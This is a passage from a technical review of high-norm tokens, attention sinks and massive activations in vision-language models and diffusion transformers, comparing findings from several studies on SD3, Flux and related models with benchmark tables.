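The two findings may be compatible. Jiang's maps compare image tokens only with one another, so a token can stand out even if it receives little of the total attention. If all the image tokens together received 10 percent of the answer token's attention and one of them received 2 percent, that token would be the brightest spot on the map, even though most of the attention went to text. The language models also differ. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to measure the share of total attention that high-norm tokens receive in both models.

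Both groups found that removing the high norms hardly changes benchmark results. In Jiang's experiment, the average over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and no single score changed by more than 0.8 points. Fan and colleagues deleted the tokens before they reached the language model:

| Image tokens deleted | General questions | Reading text | Vision-centred tasks | Hallucination tests | Average |
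|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| The encoder's high-norm tokens | 58.7 | 37.2 | 53.8 | 61.1 | 52.8 |
| The language model's own sinks | 58.6 | 37.0 | 54.4 | 61.3 | 52.7 |
| Both | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |

When the group deleted the language model's own image sinks, the attention moved to sinks in the text. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* reports the same shift. The text sinks could explain why deleting image sinks does so little harm in the language model. An image encoder without registers may have no such substitute.

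Fan's group concludes that the encoder's high-norm tokens are redundant placeholders with no information specific to the image. Part of the evidence is that the tokens' average vectors have cosine similarities above 0.99 between images. As with registers, the smaller entries could still differ. Deleting the tokens is a better test, but it shows only that these benchmarks don't require them. Other tokens may contain the same information.

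Whatever its cause, the redundancy matters when speeding up a vision-language model. A pruning method that keeps the 64 patches, out of 576, with the most [CLS] attention could fill eight of those places with tokens that the language model doesn't need.

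## Diffusion transformers as a contrasting case

A diffusion transformer, or DiT, generates an image from random noise by removing some of the noise at each step, typically over 20 to 50 steps. A text prompt or class label guides the process. At each step, the network receives the noisy image as patch tokens, along with a timestep $t$ that falls from $T$ (pure noise) to 0 (finished image). Many DiTs work on a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels.

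The blocks resemble those of an image encoder, but their normalisation depends on the timestep. In block $k$, a small network turns the timestep and the prompt $c$ into three lists, $\gamma_k$, $\beta_k$ and $\alpha_k$, with one number per channel:

$$\hat z_k=(1+\gamma_k)\,\mathrm{LN}(z_k)+\beta_k,\qquad z_{k+1}=z_k+\alpha_k\,D_k(z_k,t)$$

The first formula, called adaptive LayerNorm or AdaLN, rescales the block's input. In the second, the residual scaling factor $\alpha_k$ sets how much of the block's output $D_k$ enters the residual stream in each channel. All patches share the same three lists.

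### The same channels in every patch

*Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (Gan, Tu and colleagues, 2025) counts an activation as massive if its magnitude is about 100 times the median. In the image generator SD3.5, all such activations are in channel 676 of 2,432. In Flux, they are in channels 154 and 1446 of 3,072. They appear in every patch of every image. The table ranks channels by average magnitude and gives each channel's average and spread across patches.

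| Model | Largest channel | Second | Tenth | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 | −44.51 ± 0.50 | 2.03 ± 1.39 | −0.18 ± 2.36 | 0.21 |
| Flux | 40.66 ± 3.99 | −31.62 ± 8.50 | −0.41 ± 3.16 | 0.13 |

The papers on DiTs call these values massive activations, but by the definitions used here they are outlier channels, like those of MAE and DINOv3. Every patch shares them, so they can't turn one patch into an attention sink the way a massive activation in an image encoder can.

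Massive activations also arise in different layers and at different stages of training in diffusion transformers than in encoders. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, found them in every layer of SD3, SD3.5 and Flux. In DiT-XL, which generates images from class labels, they appeared within the first 50,000 training iterations. In encoders, they usually start in the middle layers, and in DINOv2 ViT-g they appeared only after a third of training.

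### What sets their size

In SD3, the scaling factor $\alpha_k$ peaks sharply at channel 810, the same channel that is large in the residual stream. The peak in $\alpha_k$ could produce the large values in that channel. Suppose, for illustration, that each of SD3's 24 blocks outputs 1 in two channels, and $\alpha_k$ is 0.2 for one channel and 6 for the other. The first channel would gain 4.8 over the whole network and the second would gain 144.

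The match between the two peaks is a correlation, and a large $\alpha_k$ produces a large sum only if the blocks' outputs mostly have the same sign. Lowering $\alpha_k$ in channel 810 alone would test whether it causes the large sum there.

Gan and colleagues also varied the prompt and the timestep separately. The large value in SD3 stayed close to 150 across 1,000 prompts, but it grew steadily as the timestep fell from $T$ to 0, so it is largest when the model is refining a nearly finished image. SD3.5 and Flux behaved the same way, while in DiT-XL the growth began about halfway through.

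### Why they spoil features, and how normalising helps

Visual correspondence is the task of finding the same point, such as a cat's left ear, in two pictures. A program usually picks the patch in the second picture whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the original patch's vector. Because all the patches share the same large channels, they look alike by this measure.

Gan and colleagues fixed this without training, by taking the features after the model's own AdaLN instead of before it. They then zeroed the few channels that were still unusually large. The table shows the percentage of points that Flux features matched correctly on two datasets.

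| Features from Flux | SPair-71k | AP-10K, same species |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 29.9 | 33.9 |
| After AdaLN | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| After AdaLN, large channels set to zero | 67.1 | 62.2 |

DINOv2 scored 55.6 on SPair-71k. In a separate test of AdaLN on that dataset, Flux scored 60.9 percent with AdaLN parameters computed from the timestep alone and 20.3 percent with parameters computed from the prompt alone, which was worse than using no AdaLN. This agrees with the finding that the timestep controls the large channels.

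The group concluded that these channels hold little local information, because their values vary little between patches relative to their average. That comparison understates how much they could hold, since in Flux the two large channels vary more between patches in absolute terms than the tenth-largest channel does. Subtracting each channel's average could reveal a pattern that the large average hides.

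### What happens to generated images

To test what the channels do during generation, Gan and colleagues zeroed them in every patch after one block of SD3 and let the remaining blocks run. The resulting images kept the same objects, colours and layout but lost fine detail, such as the texture of hair and the shape of eyes. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen channels changed almost nothing.

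They then used automatic scores to compare each altered image with its original:

| Score | What it estimates | Altered image wins |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | match to the prompt | 51.2% |
| BLIPScore | match to the prompt | 46.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | human preference | 2.8% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | visual appeal | 7.8% |

The altered images match their prompts about as well as the originals but look much worse. However, the last two scores don't measure local detail specifically, since any visible flaw could lower them. The evidence that the images mainly lose detail comes from looking at them.

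As in the register experiments, zeroing also removes a constant that later layers may need. If one of SD3's 1,536 channels is 150 and the others have magnitudes of about 1, LayerNorm divides everything by about 4. Zeroing the large channel would make the others about four times larger after LayerNorm. Zeroing a random channel would cause no such change, so the random control can't rule out this explanation. Replacing the large channel with its average over patches at the same timestep would be a better test.

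Gan's group used the damaged model to improve the original one. At each step, their method, Detail Guidance, moves the prediction away from what the damaged model predicts:

$$\hat D=D+w\,(D-D_{\text{damaged}})$$

Here $w$ sets the strength. In SD3, the method raised the HPSv2.1 score from 21.84 to 28.65. It also raised BLIPScore, which measures the match to the prompt, from 66.74 to 76.52 in SD3 and from 57.60 to 80.55 in Flux. If the large channels affected only detail, BLIPScore should have improved much less. When the group combined the method with classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt, SD3's BLIPScore fell slightly (from 87.01 to 86.32) while HPSv2.1 still rose (from 28.23 to 29.87).

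### Do they also carry the content of the prompt?

Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, reached a different conclusion after testing five generators. For each image and layer, they ranked the channels by the size of their average activation over patches. When they set the top channels to zero in every layer and at every step, image quality and the match to the prompt collapsed. Zeroing the same number of the lowest-ranked channels had little effect.

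This doesn't directly contradict the results for SD3. Gan's group zeroed one or two channels after a single block, so later blocks could build the values up again. Turri and colleagues prevented this and also defined massive activations much more loosely. One of their experiments used the top 12 channels and another the top 1,024, a third of the channels in FLUX.1.

They used the top 12 channels of FLUX.2-klein to sort the patches into two clusters, then compared the clusters with an outline of the main subject. The overlap, averaged over subject and background, peaked at about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for the 12 lowest-ranked channels. The top channels therefore contain some information about where the subject is. This is another reason to doubt that large channels are the same everywhere, though most of the 12 may be far smaller than the one or two in Gan's studies.

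In their most ambitious test, they generated two images from the same noise with different prompts. They then copied 1,024 channels from one run into the other, but only in patches that showed the main subject. The score below is high only if the result resembles both original images.

| Model | Random channels | Lowest-ranked channels | Top channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 14.8 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
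| FLUX.1-dev | 18.5 | 17.4 | 19.2 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 19.1 | 19.2 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 4.0 | 4.5 | 18.0 |
| SANA1.5 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 15.7 |

The researchers interpret their results as evidence that the top channels carry the meaning of the prompt. But the top channels did far better than both alternatives only in Qwen-Image. In the other four models, copying the lowest-ranked channels worked as well or nearly as well as copying the top ones, so content from the prompt must be spread across many channels. A channel with a low average can still carry content, because large positive and negative values in different patches can cancel.

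### Reconciling the findings on local detail

*Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team as the two earlier papers, revised the claim that the large channels hold little local information. The team normalised each large channel across patches and found clear spatial patterns. Adding these normalised maps to the AdaLN features raised correspondence accuracy from 64.4 to 64.7 percent and segmentation from 55.5 to 56.1, and reduced the error in depth estimation from 0.231 to 0.220. The maps are therefore useful, but most of what they show must already be in the other channels.

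The team also tested Detail Guidance with different channels in SD3. When random channels were suppressed in the damaged model, guidance raised HPSv2.1 only from 21.84 to 23.42. Suppressing the large channels by a fixed amount raised it to 27.16, and suppressing them more strongly at late steps raised it to 28.65. When the team suppressed them only in the patches of a chosen region, the guidance sharpened that region and left the rest largely unchanged. This suggests each patch's large value mainly affects the detail in that patch.

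These findings are compatible if later layers need the large value to draw fine detail, even though the value carries little information about what to draw. The value could affect detail by controlling how strongly LayerNorm passes on the other channels, with the timestep adjusting that strength as generation proceeds. The studies don't establish this mechanism, but it would explain why removing the channels during generation harms detail while normalising them improves features. The disagreement about prompt content remains, but researchers could settle it by zeroing only channels 154 and 1446 of FLUX.1-dev, first after one block and then in every layer at every step.

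### High-norm tokens in diffusion transformers

DiTs can also have high-norm tokens, which are distinct from their outlier channels. Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026), in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, trained DiTs directly on pixels and found no patches with unusually large norms. They attribute this to the training loss, which depends on every patch. When they added registers, which are excluded from the loss, some registers developed high norms, mainly after the MLPs, as in encoders.

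The registers also improved the images, although there had been no high-norm patches to remove. After 200 epochs, they lowered the base model's FID from 7.39 to 5.30. FID measures the difference between generated and real images, so lower is better. The registers specialised, in that a linear probe identified the image's class with about 90 percent accuracy from some moderate-norm registers but only about 2 percent from the highest-norm ones.

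Wu and colleagues did find high-norm patches in the intermediate layers of DiTs that generate features of the image encoder SigLIP2 instead of pixels. Some of SigLIP2's features were already high-norm, but cleaning up the encoder was not enough to remove the high-norm patches inside the DiT. Those disappeared only when the group also added registers to the DiT. A loss on every patch therefore doesn't always prevent high norms in the middle of the network. Starodubcev and colleagues saw a similar exception in large text-to-image models, where patches occasionally became high-norm but returned to normal in the later layers.

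In text-to-image models, text tokens can take the place of registers. Starodubcev's group found high norms in the text tokens of SD3.5, Qwen-Image and Z-Image, while the norms of image patches stayed fairly even. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) identifies the fixed chat template tokens around the user's prompt as the main attention sinks in some large models. Li, Yang and colleagues found sinks in FLUX.1 and Z-Image among text tokens, at the boundary between text and image, and in image corners (*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, 2026). Only about 3 to 5 percent of heads had strong sinks.

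Removing sinks from these models does limited harm. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* reports that images still match their prompts when sinks are suppressed. However, Su and colleagues report in their survey that suppressing sinks changes the images' appearance about six times as much as masking random tokens.

### What the contrast means for image encoders

In DiTs, the large channels cover the subject as well as the background, so the recycling of background patches can't explain very large activations in general. The need for an attention sink can't either, because a value shared by every patch gives no patch an advantage in attracting attention. MAE resembles DiTs in that it also produces pixels and has only an outlier channel.

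These results don't refute either explanation for DINOv2 or CLIP, where the large values sit in only a few patches and may have a different cause. The high-norm registers, which are a closer comparison, show that a network can develop high-norm tokens without first recycling any patches, and that such tokens don't have to store a readable summary of the image. They also support the idea that the training loss helps determine where high norms appear, since the registers were the only tokens whose final state didn't affect the loss.
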